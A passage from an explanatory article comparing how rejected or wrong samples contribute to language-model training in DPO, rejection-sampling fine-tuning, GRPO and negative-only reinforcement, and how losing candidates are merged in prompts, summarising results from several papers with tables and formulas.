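| High | Worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |
| Best | None (SFT) | 35.8 | 61.6 |
| Best | Current model's own samples | 37.6 | 62.4 |

Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen response from low to best quality adds 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while changing the rejected response from high to worst quality adds 2.9. A better chosen response also widens the quality gap within the pair, so they tested the two effects separately. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

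The chosen response clearly matters more in these experiments. But in the UltraFeedback results, both columns fall or stay level at each step as the rejected response improves, and the mean drops by 2.3 points in all. This doesn't quite match Pan and colleagues' statement that performance shows no steady trend as the rejected response changes. On their other dataset, with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, the quality of the rejected response made no consistent difference.

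SFT on the best responses alone achieves 7.1 of the 9.7 points that DPO gains with the worst responses as rejected. The rejected responses therefore account for roughly 2.6 points, or about a quarter of DPO's gain. Most of that comes from TruthfulQA, IFEval and MMLU, and hardly any from AlpacaEval 2.

### When DPO turns into imitation

Pan and colleagues also prove that in one form of online DPO the rejected responses contribute almost nothing. In this form, the chosen responses stay fixed, and the current model generates new rejected ones as training goes on. When $\beta$ is small, the gradient is approximately

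$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

which is imitation of the chosen responses with a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reason is a cancellation. With a small $\beta$, every pair has a weight of about one half, so training pushes down each of the model's answers in proportion to how often the model writes it. Probabilities have to sum to 1, and pushing down everything in proportion to its own frequency changes nothing on average. In the experiments, online DPO and SFT came out close, though online DPO was slightly ahead in nine of ten comparisons.

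The proof assumes that the model's samples are used unfiltered. If a scorer has picked out the worst of sixteen, or a checker has marked an answer wrong, bad answers appear among the rejected responses more often than the model generates them, and the two effects no longer cancel. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the losers of a best-of-N batch are useless. This agrees with the count in bits, where the new information was the verdict and not the text. A losing sample can add something to training because it has been judged, and would add almost nothing otherwise.

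### Where the two accounts conflict

Pan and colleagues infer from their formula that DPO shouldn't produce responses much better than the chosen ones. This holds when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responces come from the reference model, because the formula then gives exactly $\pi^+$. But as they note, developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. If a good trait appears in 50% of the reference model's responses, 50% of the rejected ones and 60% of the chosen ones, the formula predicts it in 60% of the trained model's responses at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$. So at ordinary settings the formula predicts the kind of overshoot that produced 81 headings. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, which may be why gains on ordinary tasks are so much smaller.

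The formula doesn't favour the chosen side either. All the information is in the chosen responses if the rejected ones come from the reference model, and in the rejected responses if the chosen ones do. For the second case, *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the one distribution of rejected responses that would lead to a given target policy. The dominance of the chosen response is therefore a finding about the datasets people use, not a consequence of the DPO loss.

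A second theorem in Pan and colleagues' paper implies that DPO can't promote a good response that is missing from the data, because that response's probability doesn't change. The proof adjusts each response's log-ratio separately, as if the model were a table with one entry per response. Even in a table, the probabilities of missing responses would change, because any probability lost by the responses in the data must go to others. In a language model, all responses also share the same weights. Sharing weights can do damage, as likelihood displacement shows, but it also lets the model generalize. In the headings experiment, the model learned to write responses with 81 sections, although no response in the training data had 81. The theorem is closer to the truth for facts, since a preference between two responses can't teach the model that a certain university exists if neither response mentions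 it.

Geng and colleagues concede part of the case for chosen responses, because they found that the quality of those responses mattered until it reached the student's own level and made little difference beyond that. They built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the delta, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale and then levelled off. Chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, which is well below the student, led to lower performance than their delta predicted. Training on two of the datasets made the student worse. These paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected ones from the 32B and 14B models. Both responses in each pair were far better than the student's own, and training lowered the probability of both.

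Much of the apparent conflict then goes away. If the delta in most of Pan and colleagues' pairs was already past the plateau, widening it should add little, as they found. Chosen responses below the threshold should give poor results, and on Open Assistant 2 the low tier lowered the student's mean score from 54.5 to 53.5. The winner of a best-of-N batch meets the threshold almost automatically, because it scores at least as high as the model's other samples.

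The two accounts still disagree about whether making chosen responses even better than the student's hardly matters or limits how good the student can become. The choice of benchmarks may explain some of the disagreement. In the UltraFeedback table, moving the chosen tier from low to best raised AlpacaEval 2 by 10.7 points but GSM8K by only 1.1 and IFEval by 0.9. Geng and colleagues average over eleven benchmarks, most of which have answers that software can check. But training on their weak pairs also gave a score of 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 36.5 from UltraFeedback's best tier. Nobody has scored the two sets of chosen responses on one scale, so Qwen 3B's responses may simply be as good as those in the best tier.

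### An experiment that would separate them

A decisive test would use one student model and independently vary the quality of the chosen responses and the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. The student's own answers would be scored on the same scale, and the chosen responses would be below, at or well above its level. At each level, the student would be trained separately on pairs with a narrow gap, on pairs with a wide gap, on the chosen responses alone with SFT, and on reversed pairs. Several models would supply both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that one model's stylistic traits would not distinguish the two.

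The two accounts make different predictions. When the chosen responses are somewhat below the student's level and the gap between chosen and rejected responses is wide, delta learning predicts that DPO improves the student while SFT harms it. If the chosen responses set a ceiling, DPO could not produce that improvement. When the chosen responses are above the student's level and the gap is held constant, delta learning predicts a plateau, whereas the ceiling account predicts continued gains.

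Lee and colleagues kept a 3B model as the source of rejected solutions and increased the strength of the model that wrote the chosen ones. Results on mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed, while results on science and programming improved steadily. However, a stronger chosen model raises both the quality of the chosen response and the gap between it and the rejected one, so either could explain these results.

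Another of their results shows why the reversed runs are necessary. They trained on pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect solutions, all from the same 4B model. Accuracy on mathematics rose from the base model's 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% for all four combinations, even when the chosen solution was incorrect and the rejected one was correct. An improvement of a point or two after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the intended preference.

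### Near misses and random errors

If rejected responses do teach something, it may matter which ones are kept. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured this on multiple-choice questions. They trained two small sets of added weights for Mistral-7B, one on right answers and one on wrong answers. The system then picks the option whose probability with the first set is highest relative to its probability with the second.

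On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the original model scored 60%, and training on right answers raised this to 66%. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of this gain came early, with nearly 15 points added between 64 and 128 wrong answers. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. A few dozen wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers helped it tell true statements from plausible false ones.

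The study also compared three kinds of wrong answer. A near miss is another option from the same question, such as "salt water" when the question asks which substance is a compound. An irrelevant answer comes from a different science question, such as "reduce the energy requirements", and an unrelated one comes from a different test, such as "is playing the piano". Near misses worked best, but even unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%, higher than training on right answers alone.

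Part of the effect may come from the design of such tests. The wrong options in the training and test questions come from the same kind of source, so a copy trained on them may learn what a wrong option looks like. The score on a second benchmark, HellaSwag, rose from 85% to 96%, but a language model wrote that benchmark's wrong endings, so recognizing machine-written text would be enough to do well. School science questions are less open to this objection, but the method only chooses among given options, so it is unclear how far the result applies to models that write their own answers.

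There is still good reason to expect a model to learn more from near misses under DPO, because the gradient largely cancels on text that the chosen and rejected responses share. When the rejected response is a near miss, what remains comes mostly from the error. A response about an unrelated topic, such as playing the piano, differs from the right answer throughout, so the gradient doesn't isolate a specific error. Samples from one model for the same prompt tend to be near misses already, which is another reason to train on the responses that a best-of-N system discards.

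Theoretical work is divided on how large the gap between chosen and rejected responses should be. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues for better rejected responses, because a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no weight in the gradient. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO converges faster on pairs with large and consistent margins. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a wide gap in the scorer's ratings doesn't mean that the model in training already ranks the pair correctly, and every pair has the same weight at the start of training. A wide gap also makes the label more reliable.

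A useful rejected response should be one that the model might well write but that is clearly worse than the chosen one. "Salt water" is both plausible and definitely wrong. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that a clear difference in quality helps. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest judged difference in reasoning quality worked at least as well as training on all 16,500.

### The worst of N as N grows

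Methods that keep one losing sample usually keep the lowest-scoring one, and how bad it is depends on the number of samples drawn, N. On average, the worst of 4 samples is at the 20th percentile of the model's answers, the worst of 16 at about the 6th, and the worst of 64 at about the 1.5th. The worst of 4 therefore shows a common fault, while the worst of 64 may be a response that breaks off or repeats one line. The model almost never writes such responses, so making them rarer would hardly change what users see.

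Reward model errors also become more of a problem as N grows. If the reward model mistakenly gives one good answer in a hundred the lowest possible score, a batch of eight contains such an answer about 8% of the time, and a batch of 64 about 47% of the time. Training on these answers as rejected responses would make good answers less likely, whereas reward hacking in best-of-N selects bad answers that the reward model scores too highly.

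Experiments with small batches show no harm from using the worst sample as the rejected response. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, which had five responses per prompt, the worst response worked best as the rejected example. They also report that Khaki and colleagues (2024) compared using the worst sample with using a random one from those that weren't the best, and got similar results on several tasks. If a random choice does about as well, finding the worst sample adds little benefit.

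Pan and colleagues cite two papers that favour a large gap between chosen and rejected responses and two that favour a moderate one. Some of that disagreement could come from N, since the gap between the best and worst responses is moderate in a batch of four and extreme in a batch of 64. For large batches, picking the rejected response at random from those that score clearly below the best seems safer than picking the lowest-scoring one. The rejected examples then contain the model's faults roughly as often as it produces them, and a single badly mis-scored response is much less likely to be among them.

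## Whether penalising wrong answers works better than imitating right ones

Reward models make mistakes, so some rejected responses are good, which complicates most comparisons of chosen and rejected responses. Mathematics and programming largely avoid this problem because a checker can mark each sample right or wrong. Developers can then train on the right samples, the wrong ones or both, and measure what the wrong ones contribute.

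Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses only the right ones. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, call it RAFT, for reward-ranked fine-tuning, and describe a loop:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Check them, keep the right ones and discard the rest.
3. Fine-tune the model to imitate the right answers, then return to step 1.

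This is best-of-N turned into a training method, and it discards the same kind of samples.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to train reasoning models, also penalises the wrong samples. A widely used algorithm for it is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes an advantage:

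$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If seven are right, each right answer's advantage is +0.38 and the wrong one's is −2.65. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

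### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two signals. With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the loss for a prompt $x$ splits into two sums:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{y \text{ right}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_{y \text{ wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training on the first sum alone is positive sample reinforcement, which closely resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Training on the second alone is negative sample reinforcement, which penalises the model's wrong answers without rewarding right ones.

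At each position in an answer, the network gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the model has just written a token with probability $\pi_s$ as part of a wrong answer. Negative-only training lowers that token's logit in proportion to $\pi_s(1-\pi_s)$ and raises the logit of every other token $v$ in proportion to $\pi_v\pi_s$, where $\pi_v$ is the probability of $v$. If the token is part of a right answer, positive-only training raises its logit and lowers the others in the same proportions.

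Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem where "6" leads to a wrong answer, "7" to a right one, and "2" might begin another valid solution. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the changes are:

| Token | Probability | Logit change from penalising "6" | Logit change from rewarding "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| "7" | 0.3 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| "2" | 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.06 |

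If we apply these changes once at full size, penalising "6" gives probabilities of 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23, and rewarding "7" gives 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19. Both make "7" more likely, but rewarding "7" also makes "2" less likely, although nobody has found anything wrong with "2".

Penalising wrong answers also does little damage to ordinary language. A wrong solution contains many tokens that the model was right to write, such as the "of" in "the sum of". If such a token has a probability of 0.99, its logit falls by only about 0.01. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an entropy bonus, which is commonly used to keep a model's answers varied. The bonus makes high-probability tokens less likely, whether or not they are correct, and makes implausible ones more likely.

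### The same objective with different noise

Every answer is either right or wrong, so the probabilities of a right answer and a wrong answer sum to 1, and the negative part of the loss equals the positive part plus 1. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, so if training could sum over every possible answer, rewarding all the right ones and penalising all the wrong ones would produce the same update.

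This holds in the example. Suppose "7" is the only right token. Penalising "2" changes the logits of "6", "7" and "2" by +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. Adding the changes from penalising "6" gives totals of −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06, the same changes that rewarding "7" produces by itself.

Any difference between the methods must therefore come from how training departs from that ideal, for instance by drawing only a few samples, reusing them for several updates and capping the size of updates. The small number of samples seems to matter most. With eight samples per prompt, most right solutions never appear, and positive-only training makes those less likely while making the sampled right ones more likely, whereas negative-only training makes all unsampled solutions more likely, right or wrong.

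On a problem the model solves 90% of the time, all eight samples are right 43% of the time. When that happens, negative-only training doesn't change the model, while positive-only training still makes those eight solutions more likely and all others less likely. On a problem the model solves 10% of the time, all eight samples are wrong, also 43% of the time. Positive-only training then has no effect, while negative-only training makes the eight wrong answers less likely and the rest more likely, though most of the rest are also wrong.

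So one would expect penalties to work well when the model is usually right, and rewards when it is usually wrong. If individual updates are about equally large, random variation is proportional to the share of correct samples in positive-only training and to the share of wrong samples in negative-only training. For a model that is right 1.5% of the time, negative-only training has about 66 times as much random variation as positive-only training for the same average update.

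### What happens to Pass@k

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight samples per prompt. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To reduce noise, they drew $n$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones and used

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

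averaged over problems. A problem with two right answers in 256 samples contributes 0.44 to Pass@64.

Pass@k is the highest accuracy that best-of-k can reach, because a perfect scorer returns a right answer whenever the batch contains one. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
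| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Mostly wrong answers | 76.6 | 87.1 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalising wrong answers and imitating right ones help about equally when a user samples only once. A user who samples several times and checks the answers is better off without the model trained only on its own correct answers. Zhu and colleagues report that this model falls below the untrained one with more than 8 samples per problem, and on MATH it is already behind at 4. With 256 samples, it fails to solve 8.8% of MATH problems, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model.

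Entropy, a measure of how spread out the token probabilities are, shows the same pattern. It fell quickly with positive-only training and stayed near its original level with negative-only training, with GRPO in between.

The AIME figures are much weaker evidence. The competition has 30 problems a year, so the gap between 43.3% and 53.3% is three problems. Xiong and colleagues left AIME 2024 out of their tests because its results were too noisy. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 23% of them right within 256 tries.

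Zhu and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-4B with its mode for reasoning at length before answering turned off. With the mode on, the original model solves 94.5% of MATH problems in one attempt and 97.8% within 64. With it off, negative-only training brought the model to 94.0% and 98.0%, and GRPO brought it to 93.9% and 98.2%. Positive-only training didn't improve the model and lowered its Pass@k on MATH. The model already had the ability to solve these problems, and penalising its usual short answers was enough to bring that ability out. Rewarding the short answers that happened to be right strengthened the habit of answering briefly, which held the model back.

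With negative-only training, though, the model's performance dropped noticeably after hundreds of updates. Zhu and colleagues' best method, shown in the last row of the table, avoids this by keeping the full penalty for wrong answers and giving right ones a tenth of the usual reward.

### Imitation comes close on a single answer

Xiong and colleagues viewed discarding wrong answers more favourably. They trained two models on a large set of mathematics problems, with four samples per prompt, and tuned each algorithm separately. RAFT++, their version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, corrects for samples drawn from a slightly older version of the model and caps the size of each update. Reinforce, the basic algorithm, gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a penalty of 1. The figures are average accuracy on three benchmarks.

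| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ achieves 99% of GRPO's gain on Qwen and 95% on Llama without training on any wrong answers. It also beats Reinforce, which does train on them, on both models. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a wrong final answer is too coarse a signal for penalising a whole solution.

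Xiong and colleagues traced much of the trouble with Reinforce to prompts on which every sample was wrong, where training did serious harm. GRPO ignores these prompts because all their samples have an advantage of zero, and this accounted for most of its lead over Reinforce. The finding fits the sampling argument, because penalising a few wrong answers to a problem the model can't solve mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. When Xiong and colleagues removed prompts whose samples were all wrong or all right, Reinforce scored 56.4 and 28.5, level with GRPO.

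The results of Xiong and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Xiong and colleagues report the accuracy of single answers. On that measure, positive-only training also came close to GRPO when Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although it failed to improve Qwen3-4B. Xiong and colleagues also observed that RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, then lost entropy and fell behind. A loss of variety would show up in Pass@k at larger $k$, which their main comparison doesn't include.

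### Tasks at which the model is weak

Qwen models on mathematics are an unusual case, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether negative-only training works elsewhere in *Mirage or Method?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and on logic puzzles, for 300 steps each. The logic benchmarks are SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles, and the logic part of KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with rules that differ from common knowledge. The last column of the table shows DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

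| Model and benchmark | Before | Wrong only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 6.8 | 31.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

Penalising wrong answers did not help on puzzles that the models could hardly solve, while rewarding the occasional right answer helped a lot. Wu and colleagues conclude that the success of negative-only training depends on how well the model already does the task, which they measure by Pass@k. They also class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet penalising wrong answers worked slightly better there than rewarding right ones. This exception makes sense if the result depends on how rare right answers are, since Llama solved a third of MATH-500 before training but less than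 one in a hundred SynLogic puzzles.

The last column is the most useful for deciding whether to keep rejected samples. Wrong answers alone did not raise Qwen's SynLogic score, but combining them with right ones raised it from 24.8 to 42.6. The model's failures on a puzzle become informative once it sometimes solves that puzzle.

Wu and colleagues also give a reason to discount some of the gains on Qwen. Rewarding its answers at random raised its MATH-500 score from 40.8 to 57.5, an increase 60% as large as the one from negative-only training. Much of the improvement evidently didn't depend on which answers were wrong. Qwen may also have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 40% of the time. Wu and colleagues doubt that leakage explains the pattern, since random rewards also helped on puzzles with no sign of it.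 Random rewards lowered Llama's MATH-500 score, so its smaller gain from wrong answers is cleaner evidence.

### Negative samples in training a scorer

Best-of-N needs a scorer, and developers can train one in the same two ways. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to judge programs without running them. The model reasons at length about two to five programs for the same task, then must pick the only one that passes every test. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model to imitate only the reasoning that led to right answers, while GRPO also penalises the reasoning that led to wrong ones.

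Scorers trained with GRPO picked the correct program about 12.6 percentage points more often than positive-only scorers, and the gap was similar for models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At the smallest size, the GRPO scorer reached 44.4%, while the positive-only scorer reached 32.3%, barely above the 32.1% expected from guessing. One verdict from a GRPO scorer was more accurate than a majority vote over eight verdicts from a positive-only scorer. GRPO's lead in ranking all the programs, on a scale where 100 is a perfect order, grew from 7.2 points at the smallest size to 10.8 at the largest. The larger positive-only models stopped improving during training, and some got worse.

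These gaps are far larger than those Xiong and colleagues found when training models to solve problems, though the setup may explain part of the difference. Each GRPO step also took nearly three times as much compute at 14 billion parameters. On lists where the faulty programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests, the 14-billion-parameter scorers achieved 66.8% and 65.2%, so penalties hardly helped with near misses. But neither scorer had been trained on near misses, because the faulty programs in the training data passed at most half of their tests.

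### The usable part of a wrong solution

Both kinds of training treat every part of a wrong solution as wrong, but a long wrong solution usually contains some correct steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked for the sum of the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. The model correctly finds fourteen terms from 105 to 196, but then adds 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, which leads to a sum of 2,093. It checks this by adding all fourteen numbers and gets the correct sum, 2,107, but later returns to 2,093. A checker rejects the solution, although it contains a valid method, a sensible check and the right number.

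One experiment tested how much a model can learn from solutions that reach wrong answers. Two copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek's R1 to the same problems, one on 19,000 that reached wrong answers and the other on 19,000 that reached right ones. On AIME 2024, the copy trained on wrong solutions scored 41.67%, the copy trained on right ones scored 52.75%, and the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model scored 10.00%. On AIME 2025, the scores were 34.00%, 39.42% and 13.33%, in the same order.

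Imitating failures produced about three quarters as much improvement as imitating successes. This is probably because the student learned R1's habit of reasoning at length, checking its work and trying another approach, which is present in both correct and incorrect solutions. The result is evidence against both discarding wrong solutions and penalising all of their tokens.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to divide each wrong solution into steps and have both a large language model and a step-level reward model assess each step. If both accept a step, the penalty on it is halved during training. About 22% of the tokens in wrong solutions received this reduced penalty. The team started with a model already trained on R1's solutions and trained it further on its own samples.

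| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 49.6 | 66.1 |
| Right answers only | 62.9 | 50.8 | 64.6 |
| Both, full penalty throughout | 70.5 | 52.0 | 67.4 |
| Both, half penalty on accepted steps | 72.2 | 54.4 | 68.5 |

Imitating its own right answers made this model worse on average. Yang and colleagues think these answers were poorer than the R1 solutions it had learned from, so the training replaced good patterns with worse ones. The comparison also favours the other methods, because the positive-only run had three times the learning rate, an eighth of the batch size and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The last two rows are a fairer test because they differ only in the penalty on accepted steps, and halving it gained about one point.

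Right and wrong solutions share many valid tokens, so penalising the wrong ones also makes those tokens less likely in right ones, much as DPO can lower the probability of a chosen response. *ResRL* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing the network's internal representations of right and wrong solutions and penalising only the component of the wrong ones that the right ones lack.

### Mistakes that look right

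If most of a wrong solution should not be penalised, the most useful wrong solutions might be nearly right. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) train a model to produce such solutions by rewarding it most for answers that are wrong, follow the required format and still get a high score from a reward model. In their example, the reward model gives a correct solution 3.21, an ordinary wrong one −3.13 and a plausible wrong one 3.34.

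They used these solutions as the rejected responses in DPO, with the target model's own right answers as chosen, on models that had already been through GRPO. The table gives the mean over seven benchmarks. (The published averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

| Model | After GRPO | Then DPO, ordinary wrong answers | Then DPO, plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
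| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Of the negative examples tested, only plausible mistakes beat GRPO on all three models, and the gains are small, between 0.3 and 0.6 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the whole gain comes from a school science test and AIME, while scores fell on three of the other benchmarks. There is stronger evidence that ordinary wrong answers can do harm, at least for the 3B model. Its score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, fell from 32% to 21%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the training may have damaged the model's ability to answer in the required format.

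The direction of the effect is consistent with Hamdan and Yuret's finding that models learn more from near misses than from unrelated errors. But the gain was only half a point, and producing the near misses required a separately trained model, a new reward model and a language model as judge.

### Larger models and rarer mistakes

There is little evidence from larger models, and most of it concerns adding negative examples to standard training rather than comparing penalising wrong answers with imitating right ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised Pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered Pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with GRPO, but the Qwen3-14B test had 30 problems, so the drop in Pass@64 reflects only one fewer problem solved.

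As models improve, GRPO more often meets groups in which every sample is right, and these give it no training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds unsuccessful attempts for the same prompt, which raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score over three training runs from 29.4 to 32.0. Imitating good solutions had no such benefit. On MATH, it corrected 25 wrong answers but made 25 correct ones wrong.

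*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses negative examples to reduce a model's tendency to repeat itself. Repetition is rare in ordinary samples, so training has few chances to penalise it. The researchers steered the model's activations to produce one repetitive sample for each group and added it as a negative example. Repetition fell faster and further than with standard training at all three model sizes, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters, while general ability stayed competitive. Negative examples should help most with a fault that appears, say, once in a thousand samples, because training already has plenty of samples without it.

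All of these methods rely on the checker. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that a model trained on data that are half noisy falls further behind one trained on clean data in Pass@k as $k$ grows, and that improved algorithms don't fix this. A faulty checker makes training penalise good solutions, so a developer with unreliable tests has less reason to expect the advantages that Zhu and colleagues found.

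### The general claim for negative constraints

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that negative feedback has a structural advantage that isn't limited to certain tasks. What makes one response better than another depends on the reader, the purpose and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can specify it. Models then learn crude substitutes, such as agreeing with the user. Errors, by contrast, are discrete and checkable; for example, a citation is either fabricated or not. Each new prohibition removes some responses and never restores others, so after enough prohibitions the remaining responses should be acceptable. Cheng appeals to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a universal claim, while no number of confirming cases proves it.

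The paper has no experiments. It cites Zhu and colleagues' results as support, but those results don't test its argument. Popper's asymmetry concerns universal claims, and an answer to a mathematics problem isn't a universal claim. A checker confirms that 2,107 is right as conclusively as it shows that 2,093 is wrong. In this setting the two verdicts carry the same information, and the losses built on them differ by a constant. Negative-only training kept answers more varied because of how it treats solutions it hasn't sampled.

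Wu and colleagues' puzzles are a counterexample to the idea that eliminating errors is enough. If a puzzle has a thousand possible answers, ruling out one wrong answer raises the chance of a correct guess only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 999, while seeing the right answer removes the need to guess. Ruling out wrong answers narrows the choice quickly only when the model already puts most of its probability on good answers.

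Prohibitions in a list of rules accumulate without conflict, but training adjusts weights that all responses share, so penalising one response can make another more likely, even if earlier training had suppressed it. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained only by penalising wrong answers got worse with long training. Constitutional AI, which Cheng cites as a method built on prohibitions, also relies partly on imitation, because its first stage fine-tunes a model on rewritten answers.

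The argument is more convincing in a narrower form. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and would use negative constraints only for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. A capable model rarely commits serious violations, and these are often easier to identify than the best possible answer. Penalties worked well in the experiments under the same conditions. But a model that refuses every request breaks none of the prohibitions, so its training must also reward useful answers.

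## Whether wrong answers in the prompt help or mislead the model

People who can't change a model's weights can still put the losing candidates back into the prompt and ask for one new answer. Researchers call this fusion or aggregation, and "merging" here refers to both. Unlike TPO's critique prompt, which labels a winner and a loser, a merging prompt usually presents the candidates without scores or labels, so the model has to identify which parts are right.

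### The case for merging

The argument for merging answers is that a losing answer usually has some good parts. *LLM-Blender* (2023), an early system built on this idea, ranks the candidates and then uses a small model fine-tuned for this task to write a new answer from the top few.

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model has to find the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1. All four candidate solutions noted that a multiple of 5 can't end in 1, but only the fourth noted that an even number can't either. The merged solution used that observation, which leaves only products of powers of 3 and 7. There are ten of these, and 1, 21 and 81 end in 1, so the answer is 103. The merged solution also put the ten numbers in a table, which no candidate had done.

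The simplest general method is Fusion-of-N, from Khairi, D’souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*:

1. Sample several answers, shuffle them and number them.
2. Give a large general-purpose model the question and all the answers, and ask it to compare their strengths and weaknesses.
3. In the same reply, have it write a new answer that combines the best parts and leaves out the weak ones.

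Khairi and colleagues found it important to tell the model to discard the worst parts as well as use the best. *Thomson* (2026), which also uses merging prompts, adds an instruction not to mention the candidates, because otherwise phrases about combining the best of both responses appear in the answer.

### Merging against best-of-N on the same samples

Khairi and colleagues applied best-of-N and merging to the same five samples per prompt, on about 500 difficult prompts in each of eleven languages. They used GPT-4o to compare each method's answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

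When Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, wrote both the samples and the merged answers, merging had an average win rate 3.8 points above best-of-5. It was ahead in nine of the eleven languages, by as much as 9.6 points in English, and behind by 3.5 points in Chinese. With samples from Aya Expanse, an 8-billion-parameter model, the average lead was 8.0 points. But the much larger Command A still wrote the merged answers, and it might have done as well without the samples.

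Merging also requires generating a sixth output, but the extra output probably doesn't explain the gain. With two samples, merging raised the win rate by 6 points, and best-of-N needed about twice as many samples for a similar gain. Neither method improved much beyond seven samples.

Merging can also give a better result than choosing the best sample. In translation, where comparison with a reference text identifies the best of the five samples, the merged translation scored higher than that sample in three of ten languages.

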